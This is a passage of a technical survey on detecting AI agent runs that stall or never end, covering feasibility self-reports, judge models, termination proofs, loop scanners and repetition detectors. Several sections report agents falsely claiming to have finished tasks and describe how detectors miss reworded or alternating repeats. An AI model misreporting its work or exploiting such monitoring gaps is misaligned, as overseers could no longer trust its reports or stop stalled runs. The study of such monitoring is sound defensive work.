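Stopping at the first "impossible" was still worthwhile. It saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule saved this much even though the models identified failure so late, probably in part because a single "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have given a different answer a turn later. The rule can therefore act on early reports that barely affect the averages.

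The savings were calculated from recorded runs and don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model. Longer runs also give the model more chances to stop a successful run by mistake. Opus wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2% of the points it judged in successful runs. If such errors were independent, a successful run with 50 questions would have a 67% chance of being stopped. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but operators of long runs should still ask less often or require the same answer twice before stopping.

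Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge feasibility in the box puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But on a different task, trained models earned only 17–36% of the reward they had earned on the first. Training of this kind therefore loses the main advantage of self-reports, which is that the same question works for any task.

The results of the two studies are compatible. In one study, the model reported its current stage in a tag that it had to remember to add while talking to a customer. In the other, it answered a separate question about the future, with the budget and the spending so far in the prompt. A model can be behind in reporting what it has done and also too optimistic about what remains. The standard of success also differs, because a stage report fails whenever it is wrong, while a stopping rule saves money if it catches some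 failures and rarely interrupts a success. If the model wrongly answers "feasible", the operator loses only the cost of the question compared with having no rule.

### Leaving the decision to continue with the model

A model can waste many tokens when nothing limits its decision to carry on. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) reports one such case from a multi-agent platform for long scientific projects. The developers let a model judge whether another agent should continue, and the system spent 47 turns and 6.7 million tokens busy-waiting, or about 143,000 tokens per turn. The paper describes the case in one sentence and doesn't name the task or the model, so the case shows only that such a failure can happen.

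Their replacement moves the decision into ordinary code. When an agent reports that it is blocked, the program computes a fingerprint of everything the other agents have produced and does not restart the blocked agent until that fingerprint or the agent's instructions change. The fingerprint excludes the blocked agent's own files because its report is a new file and would otherwise count as a change. The agent's report triggers the check, but another report can't lift the block.

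### A second model as judge

Another model can assess the run instead. Some systems do this at every step, including Microsoft's Magentic-One, whose orchestrator checks whether the team of agents is making progress. A second model isn't biased by earlier claims of its own, but its only evidence may be the same misleading trace.

The measured error rates vary widely. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged 80 finished computer tasks against a list of required items and agreed with human judges on 75 of them. The other five were among the 20 tasks that the humans passed, and the model failed them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished but the state of the environment shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents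 that explicitly signal completion. According to Wang and colleagues, the model judges in Advani's study reached an AUROC of at most 0.65 at telling such cases apart, even when they had the correct specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random pair of cases in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In Advani's study, some agents on AppWorld read a lot of data, changed nothing and then claimed to be done. The judges were misled because they took longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar errors with phone tasks. Judges accepted partly complete work or missed a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected real successes when the change, such as a deleted database entry, didn't appear on the screen.

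People can make the same mistake. In a case from *GAUGE* (2026), a customer asked for a change to all pending T-shirt orders, and the agent said it had made the changes, but it had left one order unchanged. Two automatic satisfaction measures gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave it 5.5. In another case, an airline agent made the wrong booking, but the customer was delighted. One measure gave that conversation 7, while a judge model from a different provider gave it 1. A different model can catch an error that others miss, though one example doesn't show how often.

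What the judge can observe seems to matter at least as much as which model it is, as in Park and Choi's website experiment. Most of the figures above come from finished runs. Deciding halfway through a run whether slow work is making progress is harder, and none of these studies measured how often judges get this wrong.

### What a self-report can decide

An agent's report that it has finished is a good reason to run a check. When the agent claims that all 12 tests pass, the harness can run them and send the agent back to work if any fail. Similarly, the IdeaHorizon platform checks for unmet obligations when the model stops calling tools, and can return them to the model as a new turn. Wang and colleagues cite Advani's finding that false success was about ten times rarer in the one domain where an independent simulator could verify the state. If a task has no such check, as with an essay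 or an open research question, a person should review the result before anyone relies on it.

A report that the task is impossible is also worth acting on, especially if the model gives it when asked directly. Unless the task is easy to restart, the monitor should save the agent's work or ask a person before ending the run, because some of these runs would have succeeded. A missing report means very little, so the harness can ask for it again and shouldn't end the run.

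A monitor should give the least weight to an agent's reports of steady progress. An over-optimistic model will keep making such reports on a failing run, and a monitor that restarts its window after each one can no longer guarantee that the run will end or raise an alarm. If reports can only trigger an alarm or a check earlier, the guarantee holds, because the window on the measured potential still runs out at the same step whatever the agent reports.

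## Can a plan or loop that never ends be found before it runs?

The window rule detects a stalled run only after the run has wasted a full window of steps. Sometimes the fault is already in the agent's plan or harness code before the first model call, and a program can look for it there.

### Plans that contain loops

A plan for a job of unknown size usually needs a loop. Suppose an agent has to move a code base to a new version of its programming language, using two rules:

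- If files are left to convert and the build has errors, fix errors.
- If files are left to convert and the build has no errors, convert a file.

The plan ends when no files are left, and a separate job handles any errors from the last file. Nobody knows beforehand how many errors a conversion will cause or how many a fix will clear.

Qualitative numeric planning is a way to reason about such plans without knowing the amounts. Its variables are numbers that can't go below zero, such as the number of files left or the number of errors. The description of an action states which variables it raises or lowers, but not by how much, and a rule can test only whether a variable is zero. The model assumes that in any one run, every fall is at least some fixed amount, unless it takes the variable to zero. The minimum fall *d* served the same purpose in the window rule.

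Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues introduced this model in 2011, along with SIEVE, a test that determines whether a plan ends. Bonet and Geffner's *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (2019) gives a slightly more general version, and the conversion plan has the same structure as one of the paper's examples. The conversion plan acts in only two situations because its rules test only for zero.

| Situation | Action | Effect | Possible next situations |
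|---|---|---|---|
| Files left, errors | Fix errors | Errors fall | The same, or files left with no errors |
| Files left, no errors | Convert a file | Files left fall, errors rise | Files left with errors, or no files left (end) |

### The SIEVE algorithm

SIEVE treats the situations as points in a graph, with an arrow for each possible move from one to another. It then works as follows:

1. Find the strongly connected components, which are groups of situations in which a run can get from any one to any other and back.
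2. In one component, pick a variable that some action lowers and no action raises.
3. Delete the component's arrows for the actions that lower that variable.
4. Repeat until the graph has no cycles, or until no component has a suitable variable.

The plan ends if no cycle remains. The deletions are safe because a number that never rises can fall only finitely many times. A run can therefore follow a deleted arrow only finitely often, so a run that never ended would have to keep cycling through the arrows that remain. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, note that the order of the deletions doesn't affect the final graph.

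In the conversion plan, the two situations form one component. Converting lowers the number of files left, and neither action raises it, so SIEVE deletes the arrow from a conversion back to fixing errors. One cycle remains, in which a fix leaves some errors and the agent fixes more. Nothing in that cycle raises the number of errors, so SIEVE deletes its arrow too. No cycle is left, so the plan always ends. The test gives no limit on the number of steps, though, because a single conversion might cause any number of errors.

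Now suppose the agent fixes errors by restoring the old versions of files. Converting a file lowers the number of files left but raises the number of errors, and restoring one does the reverse. Neither variable only falls, so SIEVE deletes nothing and rejects the plan. The rejection is correct because the agent can repeat these two steps forever. With three files left and no errors, it might convert a file, which leaves two files and one error, then restore that file, which brings it back to three files and no errors.

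The two plans differ in only one effect, so if the person describing the actions forgets that a fix can restore a file, SIEVE will accept the faulty plan.

A simpler test would check only that the plan can still reach its goal from every situation. The faulty plan passes this test, because any conversion might be the last one needed. Even specialists have found such loops hard to rule out. Bonet and Geffner give an example of a plan that succeeds only if one particular step brings a variable to zero. Each time around the loop, that step lowers the variable but not to zero, a later step takes it to zero at the wrong point, and the next step raises it again. A method that Bonet and others had sketched in 2017 accepted this plan. A correct plan has to pass both the simpler test and SIEVE, since SIEVE alone would accept a plan that ends without reaching its goal.

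### When the test is exact

For actions with unspecified amounts, SIEVE is sound, meaning that every plan it accepts ends, and complete, meaning that it accepts every plan that always ends. Bonet and Geffner prove completeness by showing how a rejected plan could run forever. In any cycle that SIEVE can't break, every variable that decreases also increases at some point. Since the amounts are unspecified, each increase could be large enough to cover all the decreases before the next one, so the cycle could repeat forever.

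If the amounts are fixed and known, SIEVE is still sound but no longer complete. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a loop that lowers a variable by one twice and raises it by one once. Each lap lowers the variable by one overall, so the loop must end, but SIEVE rejects it because the variable rises during the lap.

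Srivastava's own algorithm, GenSieve, adds up the changes along each path that a run might repeat. It breaks nested loops into a hierarchy and works from the inner loops outwards, because a run can combine repetitions of the loops in endless ways. In under 1.2 seconds, GenSieve proved that an example plan with eight situations in nested loops ends, which SIEVE could not prove. But GenSieve's other possible answer is "unknown", which can mean either that the plan might run forever or that the algorithm couldn't find a proof.

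The test can also be slow. SIEVE's running time grows moderately with the number of situations, but that number can double with each variable or yes-or-no fact that the rules test, so 20 of them can produce over a million situations. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) uses a stricter condition on the structure of the rules, which can be checked in less time than SIEVE takes. A program that learns plans can apply this condition while choosing what the rules should test, so that every plan it produces ends.

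### Turning the proof into a potential

SIEVE assumes that each action has the effects described for it. A language model that tries to fix an error may change nothing, or cause three more errors. The proof then no longer applies to the run, but it still shows which numbers should decrease, and a monitor can track them.

For the conversion plan, the monitor can track the ordered pair (files left, errors), which keeps the variables in the order SIEVE chose them. A conversion lowers the number of files left, and a fix lowers the number of errors without changing the number of files left. Every action that has its described effect therefore brings the pair to a new low, even a conversion that raises the number of errors from zero to 50. A single action may take the agent many steps, so the window has to be long enough for the slowest action.

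This works directly when each loop is nested inside the one before. If an outer loop contains two inner loops side by side, one may raise the variable that the other is supposed to lower. The potential must then also include a number for the run's position in the plan, placed after the outer loop's variable. This number falls when the run moves from the first inner loop to the second.

*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) describes a property that the monitor can also check. If a run follows a plan that SIEVE has accepted and returns to an earlier situation, with the same variables at zero and the same ones positive, then at least one variable must be lower than it was the first time and must not have gone above its earlier value in between. A run that goes from two errors to one and back to two, while the number of files stays at three, breaks this rule, so some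 action didn't have its described effect.

If the monitor applies this check after every action, it doesn't need a window. But then a single unsuccessful fix triggers an alarm, which is too strict for most agents. The check is more useful while an operator is testing a plan, because it shows which of the plan's actions don't have their expected effects.

### What the halting problem rules out

No test can be complete for every plan whose variables rise and fall by fixed amounts. Srivastava points out that such plans can imitate any computer program. A complete test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do.

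No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any checker that always answers, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it never stops". The checker's answer about that program would be wrong.

This rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker with any two of these properties is still possible. SIEVE doesn't handle every program. It works only with variables that change by unspecified amounts, which can't be used to count, so the question becomes answerable when the description of the actions contains less information. GenSieve doesn't always give an answer.

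A checker can also be allowed to make some mistakes. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) presents Pulse∞, which searches ordinary programs for a path that returns to the same point under the same conditions for continuing. It ignores variables that don't affect whether the loop continues, so a counter that rises forever doesn't hide the repetition. In MP4Box, a media toolkit, it found a loop that goes through the points of a drawing and moves to the next point only if the code handles the current point's type. If it doesn't, the loop examines the same point forever.

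Pulse∞ found over 30 previously unknown faults in more than 100 million lines of code, with 203 false positives. That is a lot of false positives per fault, but not many for a person to review in that much code. By default, the tool follows each loop for only three iterations. Raising this limit to 20 on OpenSSL, a cryptography library, increased the number of alerts from 12 to 27, so the default may miss some faults.

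### Loops in agent code

An agent's harness is an ordinary program, but whether its main loop continues usually depends on the model's next reply, which nobody can predict from the code. IAL-Scan, the tool presented in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), therefore checks whether the loop has a limit that holds whatever the model does. It doesn't try to prove that the loop will run forever.

The tool looks for what the paper calls an infinite agentic loop. This is a feedback path that can keep triggering costly actions, or actions that add to stored data, without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route through the program by which the output of a model, tool or agent leads to another call. Despite the name, an infinite agentic loop may stop every time in practice, because the model eventually gives a reply that ends it.

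IAL-Scan first reads a project's Python files and records the loops, calls to models and tools, additions to stored data, exits and limits. It also models eight popular agent frameworks, because much of the looping happens inside them. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares that one stage leads to another and the framework runs the loop, so the project's code may contain no loop statement. IAL-Scan then builds a graph of how these elements lead to one another and finds its strongly connected components, as SIEVE does. For each component that a run can reach and that repeats something costly, it looks for a limit.

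The limit has to cover the whole path. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns per draft, and a reviewing agent sends back each unsatisfactory draft. The writer gets ten new turns after each rejection, so the two can continue forever. The inner loop lowers the number of turns left and the outer loop raises it, so SIEVE couldn't use that variable to break the outer loop either. A limit on the number of reviews would cover the whole path.

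The paper's main example is a function in a project called bisheng that sends a conversation to a model and repeats for as long as the reply contains a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and sends it back to the model. If the request is for another tool, a "break" statement exits the inner loop over the requested tools, but the outer loop calls the model again. The function has no limit on tool requests, rounds or time. Only a reply without a tool request reliably ends it, and each search makes the next model call more expensive. A conversation that keeps growing would eventually exceed the model's input limit, which might end the loop with an error, but the run would be expensive by then.

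### What IAL-Scan found and missed

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. Code analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers examined each report and confirmed 68 of the 74, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. In each of the six false reports, the loop had a limit that was hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

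Many of the confirmed loops retry something after a failure. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant from NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until it gets a non-empty reply. A planner in another project asks the model for a new plan whenever it can't parse the last one. Both loops would work in nearly every test, because a model rarely gives an unusable reply many times in a row.

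Confirming a report meant finding a path in the code that had no limit. Nobody had to observe a run that failed to stop, so the 68 cases show where a run could go on indefinitely but not how often that happens.

Precision also doesn't measure how many loops a tool misses. The paper's comparison with two other methods lists zero missed cases for IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 loops that IAL-Scan found. The other methods' alerts give a better estimate. One method was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which searched each project for up to three minutes, and the other was a language model that read files one at a time. They flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan hadn't reported, and the researchers confirmed seven of these as real. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of at least 75 loops, or at most 91%.

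The true share could be much lower. The other methods covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so no other method checked the remaining 6,285. Even in those 264, Codex found only 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, and the file-by-file method found 23. The language-model filter's results also vary from run to run. In three runs on the same candidates, IAL-Scan reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A team that wants to miss as few loops as possible could skip the filter and read all the candidates. In the study's 264 projects, that would have meant reading 272 false candidates as well as the 68 real ones.

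IAL-Scan deliberately excludes runs that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. An agent that repeats the same command until it reaches a 200-step cap has an effective limit, so the tool does not report it. The tool can show that a project lacks a cap, but a monitor still has to detect runs that use up their steps without making progress.

### Making a process end by design

A developer can avoid a difficult proof that a loop ends by giving every loop a counter that only falls. Vanegue and colleagues recommend this for retries and call the counter "fuel". In libpng, a widely used image library, they found a function that calls itself again whenever the system interrupts it while reading a byte, with no limit on attempts. With fuel, each attempt would use one unit, and the function would report an error when none were left.

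Fuel works only if every attempt ends, so each attempt also needs a timeout. With four attempts and a 60-second timeout, a tool call takes at most four minutes, plus any waiting between attempts. Limits on nested loops multiply. If a tool tries each request at most five times, the harness calls the tool at most five times, and a supervisor runs the whole stage at most five times, one failing request can lead to 125 attempts. The process will end, but a single limit shared by all three levels would allow fewer attempts.

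Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, applies counters and timeouts to a protocol by which many agents maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent proposes an item, and others review it and accept or retract it. The process could loop in two ways. Agents can dispute an accepted item, which may survive the dispute and then face another. They can also resubmit a retracted item with new evidence. The protocol therefore limits the number of disputes and resubmissions for each item and puts a time limit on each stage. Johnson gives the length of the longest possible path as

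*L* = (*R* + 1) · (*T* + *D* · (*U* + *T*) + *E*),

where *R* is the maximum number of resubmissions, *D* the maximum number of disputes, *T* the time limit for a review, *U* the time limit for a dispute, and *E* a further finite amount of time. With two resubmissions, three disputes, six hours for a review, 24 hours for a dispute and four hours for *E*, the longest path takes 3 · (6 + 3 · 30 + 4) = 300 hours.

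As in *Bounded Loops*, the factor *R* + 1 appears because each resubmission allows a new set of disputes. SIEVE would first delete the arrows for resubmissions, because nothing restores the resubmissions, and then delete the arrows for disputes, which leaves no cycle.

Johnson calls the supporting arguments informal, and they have at least one gap. The proof assumes that the protocol retracts an item whenever a stage isn't finished in time. But when time runs out on a disputed item, the protocol freezes it and refers it to an administrator, who has no stated deadline. The formula can therefore bound only the time until the item is either settled or waiting for the administrator. The limit on disputes is also untested, because Johnson's simulation never triggered it.

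Someone still has to decide what the outcome should be when a time limit expires. In Johnson's protocol, if too few agents review a contested item in time, the operator must choose whether to accept it by default, reject it or send it to an arbiter.

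## How are repeated actions detected, and what do they show?

A loop that nobody finds in the plan or the code beforehand may still show up as repetition during the run. A repetition detector only compares the latest step with earlier ones, so it needs no measure of progress and the same detector works for any task.

### When a repeat is proof

If an ordinary deterministic program returns to exactly the same state, this proves that it will repeat itself forever, because each state leads to exactly one next state. The state includes everything that can affect what the program does next, such as its variables and its position in the code.

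Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues used this fact to build the tool described in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (2011). A user who suspects that a program has frozen can attach Jolt to it if the program was compiled with Jolt's compiler. At the start of each pass through a loop, Jolt records which parts of memory the last pass wrote to and the values they hold. If the records for two passes in a row match, Jolt reports an infinite loop and offers to jump to the code after it.

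One test case was ctags, a program that indexes source code. It scans a line of Python for the ends of quoted strings, and each pass should start where the last one stopped. But the programmer used the wrong variable, so every pass starts from the beginning of the line. The loop changes only two variables, and both hold the same values at the start of every pass.

Jolt detected seven of eight known infinite loops in five programs, each within a second. It missed the eighth, in the code formatter indent, because that loop adds an invisible character to the output on every pass, so the state keeps changing until the program runs out of memory. A loop in the search tool grep can also change the state on every pass, because it prints colour codes and printing can change counters inside the system's library. Jolt detected that loop only because its developers had set it to ignore such counters,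 which is safe as long as the program never reads them.

Jolt compares only neighbouring passes, so it misses cycles that span several passes. For example, a loop might raise *i* by one until it reaches 50, lower it to 49, then raise it again. Neighbouring passes always differ, but *i* = 49 comes back on every second pass. *EndWatch* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) catches such cycles by comparing each state with earlier ones while a testing tool feeds the program many inputs. For some simple loops, EndWatch works out beforehand which values will recur (here, *i* = 49) and inserts a check for them. For the rest, it records the states as the program runs.

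EndWatch detected 87% of the non-terminating programs in three standard benchmarks, compared with 67% for the best competing tool. It also found 18 of 20 known non-termination vulnerabilities in real projects, and the researchers couldn't obtain the source code for the other two. The proof behind it assumes that the loop is deterministic.

### Why the proof fails for agents

An agent's state includes the record that the harness sends to the model. This record keeps growing, so, like the output of indent, it is never the same twice. A monitor can't ignore it the way Jolt ignores the library's counters, because the record affects what the model does next. The model may be more likely to try something else when the record shows five failed attempts at a command than when it shows only one.

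Random sampling also means the model may respond differently to an identical record. The world outside the agent can change too, for example when a queued job starts, a website comes back online, or another agent edits the file.

The proof could apply again in the unusual case where a harness that keeps only the latest messages sends the model the same text twice. If the model always picks the most likely word and nothing in the environment has changed, the run is in an endless loop, but a monitor can rarely check that the environment hasn't changed.

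In practice, the monitor compares only a small part of the state, usually the latest action and its observation. A match is evidence that the run has stalled, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured.

### Building a detector

A practical detector can work as follows:

1. Put the call in a standard form by sorting the arguments and removing extra spaces. Otherwise, a call with the same arguments in a different order looks new.
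2. Remove irrelevant details from the observation, such as times and process numbers. A test program that prints "12 failed in 3.41s" will seldom print exactly the same line again.
3. Hash the call together with its observation. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and two different texts almost never do.
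4. Count how often the new fingerprint appears in the last *n* steps, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds *k*.
5. Look for alternation by comparing each fingerprint with the one *p* steps earlier, for *p* = 2, 3 and so on. If they have matched for many steps in a row, the agent is in a cycle of length *p*.

If the second step removed every number, the detector would treat "12 failed" and "9 failed" as the same observation and wrongly flag an agent that was fixing tests.

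The fifth step is necessary because counting in a window misses many cycles. In a cycle of *p* different steps, each fingerprint appears at most *n*/*p* (rounded up) times in the last *n* steps. If that number doesn't exceed *k*, the cycle can go on forever without an alarm. A longer window helps and uses little memory, since 10,000 fingerprints need only 320 kilobytes. But it also catches more harmless repeats, such as an agent checking the same settings at the start and end of a job.

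### Rules in current harnesses

According to its documentation, OpenHands has a detector that is on by default. It reads everything since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

- The same action produces the same observation at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
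- Two pairs of action and observation alternate for at least six cycles.
- The conversation keeps exceeding the model's input limit.

Crush, another coding agent, detects loops with a single rule in *loop_detection.go*. It makes one fingerprint per step from all the tool calls in that step and their results, and reports a loop if any fingerprint appears more than five times in the last ten steps. It doesn't check before the tenth step.

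Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, detects loops in two layers. The first checks for identical consecutive tool calls, storing only the last call and a count, and for repeated sentences in the model's text (code copyright Google, 2025). According to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, from a separate project that copies this approach, the match covers the tool's name and arguments but not the result. The second layer uses a language model to judge whether the agent is looping. A Google pull request moves the first of these model checks from turn 30 to turn 40 and increases the default gap between them from three turns to ten. It also adds instructions for the checking model to compare file paths, line numbers and contents, and to make exceptions for similar work across many files.

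The table shows how the rules for repeated tool calls apply to some simple cases. It omits Gemini CLI's second layer, whose result depends on a model.

| The agent's behaviour | OpenHands | Crush | Gemini CLI, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result at every step | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Same call and result, but different stated reasoning | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Same call with a new result each time | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
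| Two calls alternating, each with its usual result | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Three calls in rotation, each with its usual result | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

An evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), compares answers instead of tool calls. It lets a model submit up to 999 answers to each task, but a "repetition guard" ends the attempt when a separate model judges at least three consecutive submissions to be equivalent in meaning. In the condition without feedback, three equivalent answers may mean only that the tested model has settled on an answer. In the other condition, the model learns after each submission whether it was correct, so resubmitting a rejected answer is more clearly a waste.

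### What the rules miss

Crush's rule can't detect two alternating steps, because each appears exactly five times in any ten steps and the rule requires more than five. It would therefore never have flagged the agent that kept toggling a configuration file from step 10 onward. A detector that compares each step with the whole run would find the first repeat at step 12, assuming each edit returned the same test output as before. The window on the number of failing tests raised its alarm at step 17.

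Rewording also defeats exact matching. An agent can read the same log with three different commands, or send a search engine the same question in different words. OpenHands is especially likely to miss reworded repeats because it compares the model's stated reasoning as well as the call. If an agent writes "Let me run the tests" before one call and "I'll check the tests again" before the next, OpenHands treats them as different actions even if the calls are identical. The repetition guard handles rewording better because it compares meanings, but it checks only submissions, so an agent that repeats a command without ever submitting an answer doesn't trigger it.

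Detectors can also miss loops when an agent makes several calls in one step. Crush combines all the calls in a step, so an agent that rereads the same file at every step escapes detection if it also makes one new call each time. CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, pointed out that the project's rules were written for one action and one observation at a time, so they missed loops in which a single model reply issued several calls. CLFutureX proposed grouping calls by the reply that produced them.

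Crush also hashes the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, so reordering them produces a new fingerprint. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, the documentation for an agent-building kit, describes a detector that ignores changes in order and formatting. The detector also catches a model that keeps sending the same invalid JSON.

### What the rules wrongly flag

OpenHands would flag an agent the fourth time it checked a job that was still "queued", even if the job was expected to take an hour.

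OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool that is meant to be called repeatedly, such as "check_status", so that the detector never counts its calls. But the exemption also covers a job that has crashed and will stay "queued" forever, so the tool needs a deadline instead. In OpenClaw, another open-source agent, the code change *feat: add configurable tool loop detection* instead adds a separate detector for polling that makes no progress, alongside detectors for general repetition and alternation. The example settings trigger a warning at 10 repeats and treat 20 as critical. All of these detectors are off by default.

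Some useful actions return the same uninformative result every time. Suppose a tool scrolls down one screen and replies "done". After five identical calls and replies, the agent is five screens further down the page. The detector would have to compare the screens to detect this progress.

A task may call for repetition. The demonstration in OpenHands' documentation tells the agent to run the same file-listing command five times in a row. The detector flags the agent after the fourth run, although it was following instructions.

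### How common loops are

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured exact repetition in several models and then trained agents to avoid it. Their detector gives step *t* the signature *xₜ*, which consists of the call in standard form and its observation. The step is a looping action if

*xₜ* = *xᵢ* for some *i* < *t*,

and a run with at least one looping action counts as a looping run. The observation must match byte for byte. This is like a window that covers the whole run with a threshold of one match, so it flags far more runs than the harnesses above.

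The main benchmark was CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

The researchers tested most models with both full and compressed histories. In the compressed setting, the harness kept the task and the six latest messages, and replaced the messages in between with a summary written by the model. It did this whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models or 1,400 for the Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of runs that looped in each setting, then how often runs with and without loops failed in the compressed setting.

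| Model | Looped, full history | Looped, compressed | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

The effect of compression on the Gemini models looks small partly because many of their runs were too short to need a summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of runs on the tasks where its history was compressed, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with its full history. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in about 44% of runs in both settings.

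These rates shouldn't be read as estimates for working agents. The limit here was only 4,096 tokens, while the harness that McFadyen and colleagues used doesn't summarise until the history passes 130,000. The rates also vary widely between environments. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of the questions in a web research benchmark and in 96.5% of the tasks in a simulated science laboratory, although the laboratory figure comes from that environment's own repeat detector.

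Chen and colleagues also tried broader definitions of repetition. They counted a call as a near-duplicate if it used the same tool as an earlier call and either returned the same observation with different arguments or changed the arguments only slightly. Near-duplicates appeared in over three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's tasks, with or without compression. With the full history, the odds of failure for tasks that contained near-duplicates were 0.68 times the odds for tasks that didn't. A detector that treated near-duplicates as loops would therefore flag mostly ordinary exploration, which is a good reason to use exact matching even though it will miss some reworded calls.

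### Why agents repeat themselves

Agents may loop under compression because the summary has lost the record of what they did. Chen and colleagues tested this at 300 points in compressed Qwen3-8B runs, taken from 253 tasks. At each point, they sampled the model's next action eight times with the latest completed call and its observation in the history, and eight times without them. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

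The exact wording of the record made little difference. In a similar test at points where the agent had looped, a single sentence giving the action and its result worked almost as well as the original record. But the sentence had to make clear that the call had already run, because a note that the agent had only proposed the call didn't reduce repetition at all.

The missing record explains only part of the looping, since Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. The record also seems to influence the model less as more history follows it. In another test, the model repeated a call in 4.9% of samples immediately after running it, but in 16.5% at the later point where the agent had looped.

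With a ledger of tried actions added to the summary, the agent looped in 62.7% of runs, slightly more than with the standard summary. When the agent could retrieve earlier steps from a memory, it looped less often, but still in 42.7% of runs.

A monitor should keep its own fingerprints of every step outside the model's context, because if it reads only the compressed history, it loses the same records as the agent.

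### Refusing repeated calls

A harness can block a call that the agent has already made and instead return the old result with a warning. This prevents nearly all executed loops, but it hardly changes what the agent tries to do. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B with a blocker proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without one. Its success rate was 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it, and it took almost as many steps. It also used slightly more tokens with the blocker, because the model still wrote out every blocked call.

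The blocker's reported loop rate is 5.7% if only calls that ran are counted, and 46.7% if refused calls are included. The second figure is a better indicator of whether the agent is still stuck.

Blocking repeated calls can also do harm, because some of them are useful. Without a blocker, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, for example because the agent had changed the environment. A harness that always returned the old result would hide that information. It is safer to block only repeated calls to tools that always return the same output for the same input, such as a calculator.

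Chen and colleagues tried milder interventions that act when a detector finds the agent stuck. Reminding the model of the repetition or asking it to criticise its own work left the loop rate at 55–59%. Ending the run saved about two steps per task but lowered success to 21.7%, so some of the runs it ended would have succeeded.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Since the agent often fails to use records it can see, Chen and colleagues changed the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, builds pairs of training examples from the agent's own runs. Each pair has the looping action as the bad example and, as the good example, the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server task, the bad example is the repeated search and the good one is marking the server as visited. Nobody has to label the examples or know whether the run succeeded, and 82.6%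 of the pairs came from runs that failed.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model from pairs of better and worse responses. For a history *x*, a good action *y*⁺ and a looping action *y*⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

Here π is an action's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the good action becomes more likely relative to the looping one, compared with the original model.

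The table shows the results on CodeGym with compressed histories. Each model learned from pairs taken from its own runs.

| Model | Loop rate | Steps per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

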